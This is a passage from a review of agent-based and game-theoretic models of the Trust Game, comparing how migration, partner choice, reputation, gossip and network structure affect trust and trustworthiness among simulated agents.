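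Any agent can leave, including an untrustworthy trustee with neighbours of its own kind, but no agent can turn a newcomer away. The outcome at a temptation of 0.66 depended on how crowded the lattice was. The table gives the average number of neighbours when agents start in random places.

| Empty places | Neighbours | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3.6 | Only trustworthy trustees remain, and nobody earns anything |
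| 30% | 2.8 | Trustors and trustworthy trustees coexist, with the highest earnings |
| 50% | 2.0 | The same two strategies coexist, with lower earnings |

On the crowded lattice, untrustworthy trustees multiply early, and the first trustors to move take the few places to escape to. The trustors die out. Untrustworthy trustees then disappear too, even though no earnings are left for agents to compare. This is probably because agents keep moving away from untrustworthy neighbours, so the neighbours they copy are more often trustworthy than the average agent. All the remaining agents are trustworthy, but with no trustors left, they receive no money to return.

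With 30 percent of places empty, enough trustors left untrustworthy trustees and settled beside trustworthy ones, and migration stopped once the untrustworthy trustees were gone. This worked from most starting mixes. Trustors making up 20 percent of the population were enough if more than a quarter of agents were trustworthy trustees, but 2 percent were too few. With half the places empty, some agents still had no neighbours and others sat in small clusters of a single strategy, which earn nothing.

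The best density also depends on the temptation. When the temptation was below 0.2, the most crowded lattice, with 10 percent of places empty, had the highest average earnings, about 4.3. Trust fell sharply on that lattice once the temptation reached 0.2, and on the lattice with 20 percent of places empty once it reached 0.46.

Trust did not always depend on agents knowing what they would earn at a new place. At a temptation of 0.5, trust survived with 30 or 50 percent of places empty even when agents that wanted to leave ignored the earnings at the new place and moved half the time. Better information raised trust when 20 percent of places were empty, but did not sustain it at 10 percent. At the higher temptation of 0.66, better information also made some difference with 30 percent of places empty.

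Zhu and colleagues found lower trust on scale-free networks than on the lattice when fewer than half the places were empty, though leaving 30 percent empty still worked best. They intended both networks to have four links per agent, but each newcomer to their scale-free network forms three links, which gives an average of about six. The difference in trust may therefore come partly from the extra links.

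Emptying places gives agents somewhere to go, but it also leaves them with fewer neighbours. This complicates the main result, because Chica Serrano and colleagues had already found that sparse networks help trust when the game is hard. Zhu and colleagues compared their results with that earlier work, which used a different copying rule. They did not compare them with a partly empty lattice on which nobody moves, a comparison that would show how much migration itself contributes.

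Their mathematical argument for the effect of empty places cannot fill this gap because it describes a well-mixed population, where moving away is impossible. Its formula for a trustor's earnings also counts every place without a trustor or an untrustworthy trustee as a trustworthy trustee. This includes empty places, so investing looks better the more of them there are.

### Moving at random

Movement can affect trust even when agents do not choose where they go. *Generalized Trust in the Mirror* (Klein and Marx, 2018) models 1,500 agents on a 51-by-51 grid. In each round, an agent plays one Trust Game with a free neighbour, as trustor or trustee, and then moves a fixed distance in a random direction. Agents cannot recognise earlier partners, so they learn how far to trust others in general.

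This trust is a number between 0 and 1, and an agent invests if the number is at least 0.5. After each game the agent updates it:

$$\text{new trust} = (1 - s) \times \text{old trust} + s \times I$$

Here *s* is the weight of new evidence, between 0.03 and 0.1, and *I* is 1 for good news and 0 for bad. A trustor learns whether the trustee returned the money. A trustee learns whether the trustor was willing to invest, and treats this as a sign of the trustor's own experience. An agent's trustworthiness as a trustee never changes.

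Klein and Marx ran 46,080 simulations, and in the long run either everyone trusted or nobody did. Universal trust was less likely when agents moved only one place per round than when they moved further, but how much further made no visible difference. On a grid 16 times as large, moving two places per round also harmed trust.

When agents move slowly, clusters form, and the distrustful clusters expand. Suppose 60 percent of agents are trustworthy and *s* is 0.1. In a trusting cluster, half of an agent's evidence comes from trustors and is always good, and the other half comes from its own investments and is good 60 percent of the time. Its trust stays around 0.8, so it takes five bad experiences in a row to push it below 0.5. In a distrustful cluster, all evidence is bad and trust sinks towards 0, so it would take seven good experiences in a row to raise it above 0.5. Distrustful agents also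 gather evidence half as often, because they learn nothing as trustors. At the border between clusters, trusting agents are therefore more likely to become distrustful than distrustful agents are to become trusting.

This result contradicts the common view that mobility erodes trust by breaking up stable communities. Klein and Marx suggest that mobile people in the studies behind that view may simply be less trustworthy, a difference their model excludes. Their agents have no strategies to copy and their earnings have no effect, so the result is about how a belief spreads and cannot show whether trustworthy agents do better than others. It does suggest that the migrants in Zhu and colleagues' model could increase trust partly by mixing the population, whatever their reasons for moving.

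### Choosing trustees in a growing network

Instead of changing places, agents can build the network themselves. Chen and Zhang, in *An Agent-Based Skeleton of the Network-Based Trust Games*, outlined a model in which every agent can be trustor and trustee at once and divides its wealth each round between its trustees and its own pocket. The multiplier is not fixed at 3 but depends on the network:

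$$\tau = 1 + c\,\frac{n}{N}$$

*N* is the size of the population, *n* is the size of the largest group of mutually linked agents that contains both partners, and *c* measures how much such groups raise productivity. In a population of 100 with *c* at 1.1, an investment is multiplied by 1.022 in an isolated pair and by 2.1 when everyone is linked to everyone.

An agent whose wealth has grown adds one trustee, usually one that has invested a lot in it. An agent whose wealth has not grown drops one, usually the trustee that returned least. Trustors choose their trustees, who cannot refuse, and both know only what happened to them in the last round. Because dropping a trustee depends on the agent's total wealth, an agent whose wealth is growing keeps even a trustee that returns nothing, though it may send that trustee less.

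The parameter *λ* sets how strongly agents respond to returns and investments. Later simulations of this design followed 100 agents for 100 rounds. When agents did not respond (*λ* = 0), those in the least productive setting (*c* = 0.2) ended with fewer than 30 partners on average, compared with more than 75 in the most productive (*c* = 1.1). Wealth differed between the two settings by a factor of 15. Growth gave agents more links, which in turn raised the multiplier.

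Responding to partners' behaviour made the population poorer and, at high productivity, less equal. The Gini coefficient is 0 if everyone is equally rich and close to 1 if one agent owns everything. It fell to about 0.1 among agents that did not respond, but stayed near 0.3 when *λ* was 1.

Indifference worked so well because the formulas make indifferent agents generous. At *λ* = 0, an agent gives itself and each partner an equal share, so with nine trustees it invests 90 percent of its wealth, and with nine trustors it returns 90 percent of what it holds for them. At *λ* = 1, a trustee returns about 148 times as much to a trustor who sent 6 units as to one who sent 1, so the gains go to the largest investors.

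By contrast, wealth was spread more evenly, but grew more slowly, when agents expected a new trustee to double their money. Actual returns were at best barely above the amount invested, so this optimism drew money away from established groups with higher multipliers.

All agents follow the same rules in these simulations, so there are no defectors for cooperators to escape. The advantage of having many links is an assumption of the model, and agents must add a trustee whenever they grow richer. The model shows how trade might spread through a network in which connections are productive, but not whether choosing trustees protects honest agents from dishonest ones.

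### Cutting a link when trust runs out

*Modeling financial networks based on interpersonal trust* (Klabunde and Roos, 2013) describes a model of business angels, private investors who finance new companies, in which some entrepreneurs are worth avoiding. An investor's initial trust in an entrepreneur depends on the distance between them. Trust rises when returns are better than average and falls when they disappoint. Investors tell each other about their returns, so each can judge its own entrepreneurs against others. Only the investor can cut the link, and does so if trust drops below a threshold.

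In Roos and Klabunde (2014), investors earned most when their trust reacted moderately to returns. Unproductive companies stayed in the market if investors trusted too much, while investors who trusted too little ended profitable relationships over minor setbacks.

Klabunde (2016), in *How much should an investor trust the startup entrepreneur?*, found that investors as a group do best if they compare returns critically but are tolerant towards entrepreneurs they already finance. A single investor does better by being less easily disappointed than the others, but reducing trust in larger steps when disappointed. If all investors do this, too many unproductive companies survive and the average return falls.

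When critical investors withdraw in this model, weak companies lose their capital and the remaining companies are better on average, which benefits all investors. Critical investors sometimes lose out by leaving a good company after a bad year, while tolerant investors can avoid that loss and still benefit from the better market. Plain investors benefited from rewarders in the same way on the chessboard lattice.

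The entrepreneurs in this model differ in productivity, so low returns are mostly a sign of a weak business rather than a betrayal. Real trustors often cannot tell the two apart.

### Walking out of a partnership

*The Condition for Generous Trust* (Obayashi, Inagaki and Takikawa, 2016) centres on this confusion, in a model without a network. If the trustor does not invest, both players earn 1. If it invests, the trustee's project succeeds with a probability called competence. After a success, an honest trustee leaves both players with 4, while a dishonest one keeps 6 and leaves the trustor with nothing. After a failure, both get nothing, so a trustor that receives nothing cannot tell whether its partner cheated or the project failed.

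In the simplest version, a pair plays for up to 100 rounds, and the trustor either never leaves or leaves for good after one failure or two in a row. A tenth of relationships also end by chance each round. When competence was below about 0.47, the trustor left after one failure and the trustee cheated in the only equilibrium (a state in which neither player can do better by changing strategy alone). From about 0.26 upwards, both would have done better if the trustee had been honest and the trustor had never left. Above 0.54, the only equilibrium was a mixture in which trustors sometimes never left and sometimes left after two failures, and trustees were sometimes honest.

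A trustor benefits from tolerating one failure. At a competence of 0.65, a trustor that leaves after a single failure keeps an honest trustee for about 3 rounds on average, ignoring separations by chance. One that leaves only after two failures in a row keeps an honest trustee for about 11 rounds. This tolerance gives a trustee that always cheats only one extra round.

Obayashi and colleagues then simulated 250 trustors and 250 trustees who could find new partners. A trustor picks a trustee from those without a partner, and after each game decides whether to stay. It knows only the last result of its partner or of a candidate. This gives four types of trustor:

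| | Leaves after a failure | Stays after a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Picks only trustees whose last result was good | Strict | Generous in staying |
| Picks anyone | Generous in picking | Generous throughout |

Trustees honour trust always, half the time or never. After every 100 rounds, players imitate more successful players in their own role, with occasional random changes.

Trust and generosity survived once competence exceeded about 0.6. Below that, strict trustors dominated. In a typical run at a competence of 0.65, strict trustors also did best in the first five generations, when trustees betrayed trust about half the times they could. Trustees later became more honest, and strictness became a disadvantage. Of some 190 trustees waiting for a partner, about 120 had good intentions but a bad last result, and strict trustors never picked them.

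At this competence, investing in an honest trustee brings 2.6 on average, and staying alone brings 1. As a rough estimate, if all trustees are either always or never honest, forgiving one that has just failed and investing again is worthwhile for the next round when more than about 64 percent of trustees are honest. At 50 percent, a failure is more likely to mean betrayal, and leaving is better.

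Obayashi and colleagues are inconsistent about which generous types then coexist. In their main results, they list trustors that were generous in staying and trustors that were generous throughout, but their explanation and conclusion concern trustors that were generous in staying and trustors that were generous in picking. In the second version, the two types depend on each other. Trustors that pick anyone give unlucky trustees another chance and punish cheats by leaving, while trustors that stay punish cheats by not picking them. When trustors that stay became rarer, trustees became less honest.

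All trustees in this model are equally competent, so trustors never have to replace a partner who is honest but incapable. Trustees cannot leave a trustor. Trustors can see a stranger's last result, which already gives them a little information about reputation.

### Exit, choice or number of links?

Trustworthy agents gain in the migration model, in the partnerships of Obayashi and colleagues, and in Boero and colleagues' network with replaced links, and in all three agents can leave their partners. Exit alone is not enough. Boero and colleagues' agents could also leave under the rule that gave new links only to isolated agents, and trust hardly changed. Exit also could not protect trustors on the most crowded lattice in the migration model.

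Choosing the new partner well seems less important. Boero's agents got new partners at random, and Zhu and colleagues' agents could move almost blindly if enough places were empty. In Obayashi and colleagues' model, careful choice by trustors even left many honest trustees idle. But if no trustor looked at past results, a cheat would be as likely as anyone else to get the next partner.

The number of links has no consistent effect. Additional links rewarded trustworthy agents in Boero's model, but on the crowded lattice more neighbours exposed trustors to more untrustworthy trustees. In the partnerships without a network, agents have at most one partner at a time, so honest trustees can gain only by spending more rounds in a partnership.

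Exit has to change how often each type of agent plays. It does this through links in Boero's model, through time in the partnerships, and through whether trustors are nearby in the migration model.

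## What does reputation add, with and without a network?

Reputation gives trustees a reason to be honest even in a well-mixed population, where trust disappears in most models without it. The effect of adding a fixed network is less clear. In one simulation run with and without a network, the network made trustors more willing to invest but trustees less honest, whereas in Tarnita's theory it works together with reputation to promote honesty. The evidence is limited because few modellers have run the same game with reputation both on and off a network.

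In the models below, a trustee's record is public information. A trustor either knows it or doesn't, and agents don't have to pass it on to one another.

### How much do trustors need to know?

Suppose a trustee can keep *H* from an investment if it returns a fair share and *B* if it betrays the trustor. With probability *q*, a trustor knows the trustee's record and refuses to invest if the trustee is a betrayer. Trustors who don't know the record invest anyway. An honest trustee then earns *H* from every trustor it meets, and a betrayer earns *B* from only a share 1 − *q* of them. Honesty pays if *H* is greater than (1 − *q*)*B*, or

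$$q > 1 - \frac{H}{B}$$

If an honest trustee returns a share *r* of what it holds, *H*/*B* is 1 − *r* and the condition becomes *q* > *r*. For example, a trustee who holds 18 and returns 9 keeps 9 from every trustor. A betrayer averages 10.8 if 40 percent of trustors know its record and 7.2 if 60 percent do, so honesty earns more once over half of them know. If the trustee returns only 6, just enough for the trustor to break even, it keeps 12, and honesty earns more once over a third know.

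In the first worked example, defectors fell behind cooperators once a third of the cooperators knew about them, even though cooperators returned half. Those defectors also never invested, so they missed the profit that cooperators made as trustors. A trustee who only chooses between returning and keeping does not face this loss.

Suspicion lowers the threshold. If only a share *t* of the uninformed trustors invest, honesty pays when

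$$q > \frac{tr}{1 - r + tr}$$

With *r* and *t* both at one half, *q* must exceed one third instead of one half. If no uninformed trustor invests, a betrayer earns nothing, so any positive *q* is enough.

Manapat, Nowak and Rand (2013), in *Information, irrationality, and the evolution of trust*, simulated how the behaviour of both sides evolves under such conditions. A trustor sometimes learns exactly what share a trustee will return and invests if that share is profitable. Without any information, trust and returns both disappeared. Rauwolf and Bryson (2018), in *Expectations of Fairness and Trust Co-Evolve in Environments of Partial Information*, repeated the simulation with 500 trustors and 500 trustees, a tripled investment and 500 games per trustor in each generation. When a trustor met one trustee at a time, trust began to fail once *q* fell below 0.3, which is close to the one third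 that the formula gives for the smallest profitable return.

Trustees in these runs returned barely more than a third of what they received. An informed trustor invests whenever the return is above a third, so a trustee attracts no extra investment by offering more. The trustor ends up with little more than the 1 unit it started with, and the trustee keeps almost 2. Information therefore makes trade possible, but trustees collect nearly all the gains.

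The formula may also explain why trust can rise and fall in cycles when information is scarce. When most uninformed trustors invest, trustees earn more by betraying them, and honesty declines. Uninformed trustors then lose money and stop investing, so trustees have only informed trustors left to attract. Honesty becomes more profitable again, and blind trust later recovers. Prosocial World's (2013) plain-language account of the work by Manapat and colleagues likewise describes changes in trustworthiness as preceding changes in trust, and the cycles as inevitable if too little information circulates.

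According to Rauwolf and Bryson, selection still favours trust when the information costs something, or when it is delayed and inconsistent. Manapat and Rand (2012) studied the second case in *Delayed and Inconsistent Information and the Evolution of Trust*.

Trustors can get a larger share of the gains if they can turn down a poor offer and invest elsewhere. Suppose a trustor knows that one trustee returns 35 percent of a tripled investment, while trustees with unknown records return 45 percent on average. For each unit invested, the known trustee would return 1.05, and an unknown one would return 1.35 on average. In the simulations by Rauwolf and Bryson, trustors who both trusted strangers and refused trustees known to return little earned more than trustors who did only one of the two.

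### Few trustors have to check

The formula assumes that every trustor who has a record uses it. *Coevolution of Trustful Buyers and Cooperative Sellers in the Trust Game* (Masuda and Nakamura, 2012) drops this assumption in a mathematical model of an online marketplace. The population is infinite, agents never change roles, and the same two agents practically never meet twice. Trustees have a score of good or bad. Trustors have no score and follow one of four strategies: invest in anyone, only in trustees with a good score, only in those with a bad score, or in nobody. If the trustor invests and the trustee is honest, both earn *h*, which lies between 0 and 1. If the trustee betrays the trustor, the trustee earns 1 and the trustor makes a loss.

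After each investment, the trustor rates the trustee, and all other trustors see the new score at once. Some trustors rate truthfully, and the rest give a good score no matter what happened. Trustors occasionally make mistakes when rating and when deciding whether to invest.

The model has two stable outcomes. In one, nobody invests and every trustee would cheat. In the other, most trustees are honest, and some trustors invest in anyone while others check the score. If all trustors rate truthfully and mistakes are very rare, the share that checks settles at 1 − *h*, which is the threshold from the formula with *H* = *h* and *B* = 1. When *h* is 0.8, a fifth of the trustors check the score and the rest invest in anyone.

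The share of checkers doesn't rise further because trustors who check miss out on honest trustees who have a bad score by mistake. If almost all trustees are honest, those missed profits outweigh the losses from the few betrayals that checking avoids. Trustors who invest in anyone then do better and become more common, until betrayal becomes profitable again.

Cooperation can also survive when many trustors rate carelessly. In one example from Masuda and Nakamura, at least 60 percent of trustors had to rate truthfully when honesty had a low payoff, but only 3.8 percent had to when its payoff was almost as high as that of betrayal. If too few rate truthfully, cooperation disappears because betrayers keep recovering their good scores.

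The model's weak point is that it treats truthful rating as effortless. Real trustors have to make an effort to report what happened, and each could leave that to the others. Masuda and Nakamura suggest rewarding those who rate, or denying access to the scores to those who don't.

Reputation also does little to start trust where there is none, because a trustee's score changes only when somebody invests in it. In a population that has almost stopped investing, an honest trustee has little chance to prove itself. Which of the two outcomes a population reaches depends on its starting mix. More starting mixes lead to cooperation as the payoff for honesty rises and more trustors rate truthfully.

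Earlier simulations gave similar support to reputation. In *A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm*, Zheng, Ou and colleagues (2026) describe Bravo and Tamburino's 2008 simulations as an early demonstration that reputation can bring about trust among agents who copy one another. Those simulations modelled exchanges in which one side moves first.

### A referee on a social network

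In *Adaptive Reputation Promotes Trust in Social Networks*, Hu, Li and colleagues (2021) placed agents with public scores on networks. The agents are trustors, trustworthy trustees and untrustworthy trustees, as in the group game of Abbass and colleagues. A third party, rather than the trustors, watches all agents and raises or lowers their scores according to their conduct. A trustee whose score falls below a threshold counts as untrustworthy.

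Whether reputation works depends on the threshold and on rationality, which governs how far trustors let the scores guide their investments. When trustors could see the scores, the share of untrustworthy trustees fell only if rationality was high enough, at every threshold. Trust could spread even when trustors sometimes invested against the evidence, if the threshold was high enough. A high threshold probably helps because it exposes a betrayer after fewer betrayals, which makes up for trustors who ignore some of the warnings.

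If a trustor ignores a score, the effect is the same as if it never saw the score, so rationality resembles *q* in the formula. For the payoffs of the group game, *H*/*B* is *R*<sub>T</sub>/*R*<sub>U</sub>. At the three temptations that Chica and colleagues tried, 0.11, 0.33 and 0.66, trustees earn more by being honest if trustors avoid betrayers in more than about 10, 25 and 40 percent of cases, respectively. The formula is only a rough guide to the simulations because it treats each trustee separately, whereas trustees in the group game share the investments equally.

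Trustors in such a group can also decide whether to invest based on how many trustees are trustworthy, without knowing which ones. In *Conditional investment strategy in evolutionary trust games with repeated group interactions* (2022), conditional trustors invest only if the group contains enough trustworthy trustees.

A good reputation may cost the trustee something besides the money it returns, such as advertising or certification. Xia, Hu and Zhao (2022) found that reputation can still raise trust on a network when it is costly to build (*Costly reputation building still promotes the collective trust within the networked population*). By the formula, if the trustee who returns 9 of 18 also spends 1 per game on its reputation, it keeps 8, and the *q* it needs rises from 50 to about 56 percent.

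### Judging an act by whom it affects

In Masuda and Nakamura's model, a trustee's score depends only on its own actions. Under second-order reputation, the score also depends on the other agent's reputation. One such rule, stern judging, gives agents a good score for refusing to help someone with a bad score, and a bad score for helping them.

Modellers developed these rules for games in which every player can help and be helped. In those games, if scores depend on actions alone, a player who refuses to help a known defector is scored as a defector too. Masuda and Nakamura point out that their Trust Game avoids this problem because trustors have no scores, so refusing a bad trustee can't damage a trustor's reputation. Second-order rules should therefore matter most when agents play both roles with a single score.

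Reputation rules can also do harm. If a rule excuses bad treatment of agents with a bad score, a trustee could keep such a trustor's money without damaging its own reputation.

*Second-Order Reputation Promotes Cooperation in the Spatial Prisoner's Dilemma Game* compares four reputation rules in the prisoner's dilemma on networks. According to *Shaping the learning signal in a combined Q-learning rule* (2026), such work shows more cooperation than network reciprocity produces alone. In the group Trust Game on a network, which two of the studies cited by Lim and Masuda examine, second-order scores can also greatly reduce the number of untrustworthy trustees. These comparisons show that adding reputation to a network helps, but they do not show whether reputation works better with a network than without one.

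### Agents that learn by trial and error

Zhu, Xing and Xia (2025) combined second-order reputation with Q-learning, a method in which an agent learns from its own results instead of copying others. The agent keeps a table with one value, *Q*, for each action in each situation. It usually chooses the action with the highest value and occasionally tries one at random. After each round, it updates the value of the action it took:

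$$Q_{\text{new}} = (1 - \alpha)\,Q_{\text{old}} + \alpha\,(\pi + \gamma M)$$

Here *π* is what the agent has just earned and *M* is the highest value in the situation it now faces. The learning rate *α* sets how quickly new results replace old experience, and *γ* sets how much weight the agent gives to future earnings.

For example, suppose a trustee values returning money at 30, with *α* at 0.1 and *γ* at 0.8. It returns 9 of 18, keeps 9 and faces the same situation again. The value of returning becomes 0.9 × 30 + 0.1 × (9 + 24), or 30.3, and climbs towards 45 if the trustor keeps investing. Betrayal that ends the relationship is worth 18, so the trustee learns to return. With *γ* at 0.3, returning would be worth about 13, and the trustee would learn to betray. The two options are worth the same when *γ* is 0.5, or 1 − *H*/*B*, which is also the threshold for *q*. A trustee can therefore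 be honest because others might know what it did or because it values its future with this trustor.

Reputation can be part of the situation the agent perceives in such a model. It can also change the reward, so that agents learn from earnings that their reputation has raised or lowered. *Shaping the learning signal in a combined Q-learning rule* describes several models of cooperation that take the second approach.

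Zheng and colleagues report that Zhu, Xing and Xia found a wider variety of lasting strategies with Q-learning on a lattice than with the Fermi rule. The group's wealth could increase even when the temptation to betray was strong. In a 2026 model by Hu, Zhu, Zhao and Xia, reputation considerably raised both trust and wealth on higher-order networks, in which a link can join a whole group of agents instead of a pair.

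Reputation's contribution to these results is difficult to measure because Q-learning can sustain trust without it. In *Decoding trust* (2023), two agents without reputations take turns as trustor and trustee. They come to trust each other when they value both past experience (a small *α*) and future returns (a large *γ*), and the same happens on a one-dimensional lattice. When a model combines Q-learning and reputation on a lattice, trust could therefore come from the learning, the reputation scores or the lattice. Comparing Q-learning with the Fermi rule isolates only the effect of the learning.

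### The same reputation with and without a network

In his Lisbon master's thesis, *Engineering Trust in Complex Networks*, Galamba (2020) ran the same Trust Game with reputation in a well-mixed population and on a scale-free network with an average degree of 4. Each of the 500 agents plays both roles, has a separate strategy for each, and copies the two strategies separately. Agents compare total earnings under the Fermi rule, and one update in a hundred is a random change.

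The trustor has no strategy of never investing. It either invests in anyone or is cautious, which means that it invests only if it knows the trustee to be honest. An honest trustee's reputation reaches it half the time. The average payoffs are as follows, with the trustor's first:

| | Trustee returns | Trustee betrays |
|---|---|---|
| Trustor invests in anyone | 2, 1 | −1, 3 |
| Trustor is cautious | 1, 0.5 | 0, 0 |

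An honest exchange in this game produces 3 in total and a betrayal produces 2, so honesty creates some wealth. The payoffs therefore favor honesty more than those of Kumar and colleagues do, though the benefit of honesty is only 1.5 times its cost.

| Setting | Trustors who invest in anyone | Honest trustees |
|---|---|---|
| Well-mixed, no reputation | 0% | 0% |
| Well-mixed, with reputation | 21% | 64% |
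| Scale-free, with reputation | 51% | 42% |

In the well-mixed population, the shares of the strategies cycled. Given the payoffs, honesty is the better choice for a trustee only while fewer than a fifth of trustors invest unconditionally, and investing unconditionally is the better choice for a trustor only while more than half of trustees are honest. Widespread honesty therefore leads more trustors to invest unconditionally, which makes dishonesty the better choice for trustees. As honesty declines, so does unconditional investment, until honesty becomes the better choice again.

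Galamba concludes that the network more than doubled trust and reduced trustworthiness. The figures for trust need some care, because cautious trustors invest too. If trustors and trustees met independently of their strategies, the shares in the table would imply these outcomes:

| Per meeting | Well-mixed | Scale-free |
|---|---|---|
| Trustor invests, trustee returns | 39% | 31% |
| Trustor invests, trustee betrays | 8% | 30% |
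| Trustor does not invest | 53% | 39% |
| Trustor's average payoff | 0.71 | 0.33 |
| Trustee's average payoff | 0.62 | 1.20 |

The network raises investment, but the additional investments go to betrayers, as do some that used to be safe. Total wealth grows, but trustors earn less than half as much as they do without the network. Neighbours on a real network tend to have similar strategies, so the true figures will differ somewhat.

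The high share of trustors who invest in anyone is also odd, because with only 42 percent of trustees honest, they average 0.25 per meeting while cautious trustors average 0.42. One explanation is that agents compare total earnings from both roles. A hub that betrays many neighbours earns a lot as a trustee, and its neighbours may then copy its behaviour as a trustor. Hubs in Kumar and colleagues' work seemed to protect whatever strategy they had for a similar reason.

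If agents copy hubs with little regard to what a strategy earns, the shares will also tend to stay near their starting values. Galamba started each run with half the agents cooperative in each role, and the network results are close to one half. A variant in which agents drew their roles at random for each meeting gave 50 and 46 percent. A run on the scale-free network without reputation would help to identify the cause, but the thesis reports none. If blind trust also stayed near one half in that run, the network or the starting mix would explain the result, rather than the combination of network and reputation.

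### What hubs can do with a reputation

Galamba then varied what the hubs did, which is possible only on a network. In one set of runs, an agent with *k* links meeting an agent with *m* links became the trustor with probability

$$\frac{k^{\lambda}}{k^{\lambda} + m^{\lambda}}$$

When a hub with 40 links meets an agent with four, the hub is the trustor 91 percent of the time at *λ* = 1 and the trustee 91 percent of the time at *λ* = −1. Trustees were more honest when hubs mostly acted as trustors, whatever the multiplier. Blind trust was higher with hubs mostly as trustees when the multiplier was low, and with hubs mostly as trustors when it was high.

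Making hubs better known had a smaller effect. Trust and honesty both rose a little when trustors had a 90 percent chance of knowing about the honesty of agents in the better-connected half and a 10 percent chance for the rest. Assigning the same probabilities at random made almost no difference, so the gain came from making the most-copied agents better known.

The strongest effect came from agents who always invest and always return. When the 29 agents with more than ten links did so, the population moved towards a state where almost all trustors invested in anyone and about 80 percent of trustees were honest. Just two such hubs raised trust considerably. Unconditional cooperators placed at random had a small effect, which was about the same with two as with 29. Lim and Masuda also found that honest hubs help, though their hubs had no reputations and could change strategy after the start.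 Honest hubs can therefore raise trust without reputation, at least where honesty creates wealth.

### Does the network add anything?

In Galamba's model, reputation raises trust from zero in a well-mixed population. Adding a network then increases investment but reduces trustworthiness. In Tarnita's theory, which covers well-mixed and structured populations, structure alone does not favor returning money, but structure and reputation reinforce each other in promoting trustworthiness once trustors sometimes know a trustee's reputation. The two results conflict, perhaps because Tarnita assumed that earnings barely affect whom agents copy, while in Galamba's runs earnings affect this strongly and hubs earn far more than other agents.

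The other studies cannot settle the disagreement. Masuda and Nakamura, Manapat and colleagues, and Rauwolf and Bryson use no network, so they show only that reputation can be enough without one. Hu and colleagues use social networks, and Xia and colleagues and the Q-learning models use networks or lattices. None of these has a well-mixed population with the same reputation scores for comparison, so they cannot isolate what the links add. Some of their networks could even sustain trust without reputation, since Chica and colleagues had already found that networks can do this in the group game when temptation is low.

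All these models also limit what a network could contribute, because the links determine whom an agent plays and copies but not what it knows. In Galamba's main runs, a trustor has the same 50 percent chance of knowing an honest trustee whether the two share ten neighbours or none. On the lattices, a referee or a common score replaces gossip between neighbours. The modeller therefore sets the *q* in the formula, although in a real community it would depend on who is linked to whom.

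## Do networks still help when reputation spreads only by gossip?

In Majewski and Giardini's Gossip-Oriented Dilemma Simulator (GODS), networks still help cooperators keep up with defectors when reputation spreads only by gossip, but the help is limited. With gossip, cooperators out-earn defectors in fewer than a third of all runs, and they end up with less money on a static network than under random matching. Unlike most of the models with public scores, GODS uses the same Trust Game and reputation rules in a well-mixed population, on a static network and on a dynamic network.

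### Agents and payoffs

Each population has only 16 to 36 agents, because Majewski and Giardini took the friendships and antipathies between them from surveys of real workplaces and school classes. Every agent starts with 20 units and is either a cooperator or a defector for the whole run. In each round it is trustor exactly once and trustee as many times as other agents pick it, which can be zero.

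An earlier version of GODS, with random matching only, appears in Majewski (2023), in *Modelowanie agentowe plotki*, a doctoral thesis in Polish whose title means "agent-based modelling of gossip". It gives these payoffs, which the calculations below assume for the later version too:

| | Trustor | Trustee |
|---|---|---|
| Trustor invests, trustee returns | −1 | +5 |
| Trustor invests, trustee keeps everything | −2 | +6 |
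| Trustor does not invest | 0 | 0 |

The trustor pays 2, the trustee receives 6, and an honest trustee sends back 1. A trustor therefore loses money even when the trustee is honest, and a cooperator can profit only when others invest in it. As in the first section's example, refusing to invest in defectors would help cooperators but make the population poorer. If half of a well-mixed population are cooperators, and they refuse every defector instead of investing in everyone, their earnings rise from 1 to 2 per round and the defectors' earnings fall from 3 to 0.

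### Image, reputation and the decision to cooperate

GODS stores each agent's image of every other agent in one square table, *I*, and the reputations it has heard in another, *R*. All entries start at 0. After a game between agents *i* and *j*, agent *i* updates its image of *j*:

$$I_{ij}(t+1) = \begin{cases} I_{ij}(t) + 0.1 & \text{if } j \text{ cooperated with } i \\ I_{ij}(t) - 0.1 & \text{if } j \text{ defected against } i \end{cases}$$

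Images stay between −1 and 1. A trustor that does not invest counts as defecting, whatever its reason. When gossip about *j* reaches *i* from an original source *s*, agent *i* updates the reputation:

$$R_{ij}(t+1) = (1-\omega)\,R_{ij}(t) + \omega\,I_{sj}(t)$$

The weight *ω* was 0.9 in the thesis, so the latest piece of gossip nearly replaced everything heard before. Majewski found that changing this weight made little difference to the results.

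A cooperator decides how to treat a partner by comparing a weighted average of image and reputation with a threshold. If it has only one of the two, it uses that one. If it knows nothing about the partner, it cooperates. Defectors don't need this calculation because they normally never invest or return anything.

Majewski and Giardini tried three sets of action rules:

| Rules | Cooperators | Defectors |
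|---|---|---|
| 1 | Cooperate with partners at or above the threshold, defect against the rest | Always defect |
| 2 | Same, but always return money to a trustor that invested | Always defect |
| 3 | Same as 2, and forgive each defector a fixed number of times | Cooperate for a limited period, then always defect |

Under the first set, a cooperator can keep the investment of a trustor it thinks badly of, which the second set doesn't allow. The third set resembles generous tit-for-tat, a strategy from the repeated prisoner's dilemma that copies the other player's last move but sometimes forgives a defection. The third set also lets defectors earn a good reputation before they start to cheat.

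### Two ways for news to travel

With full information, which Majewski and Giardini call parallel transmission, the program averages everybody's experience with an agent and gives this average to the whole population as the agent's reputation.

With gossip, an agent must hear the news from someone it knows. In the thesis, the program picks a random target, then picks one of the target's neighbours on the friendship network as the source. The message is the source's image of the target. It travels unchanged for ten steps, with one exchange per step, and then a new message starts. Agents play two opening rounds and then one round every 100 steps, for a total of twelve rounds in a run of 1,000 steps.

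An agent decides whether to pass on news based on its relationship with the listener, its relationship with the target of the news, and the relationship between the listener and the target. The first is a friendship or an antipathy, and the other two can also be absent, which gives 2 × 3 × 3 = 18 combinations. The news can be good or bad, so there are 36 cases. Majewski and Giardini used studies of real gossip to set whether the agent passes on the news in each case. For example, an agent tells a friend bad news about somebody the agent dislikes. In the thesis, agents pass on good news in 9 of the 18 combinations and bad news in 6. Neutral news counts as good.

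Gossip gives agents far less information than the full-information system does. In a group of 25, agents can hold 25 × 24 = 600 opinions of one another, and full information updates all of them before every round. Ten gossip messages with at most ten listeners each can update no more than 100, or one in six, and fewer when agents don't share what they know.

### Static and dynamic play

The links for playing are separate from the friendships that carry gossip. To build the playing network, the program links each agent to *d* random others, so every agent has at least *d* links. On a static network a trustor picks a trustee with these probabilities, where *k* is the trustor's number of links and *N* the size of the population:

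$$\text{each neighbour: } \frac{0.95}{k} \qquad \text{each other agent: } \frac{0.05}{N-k-1}$$

In a group of 20, an agent with four links has a 23.75 percent chance of picking each neighbour and a 0.33 percent chance of picking each of the other 15 agents, so it is about 71 times as likely to pick a given neighbour as a given outsider.

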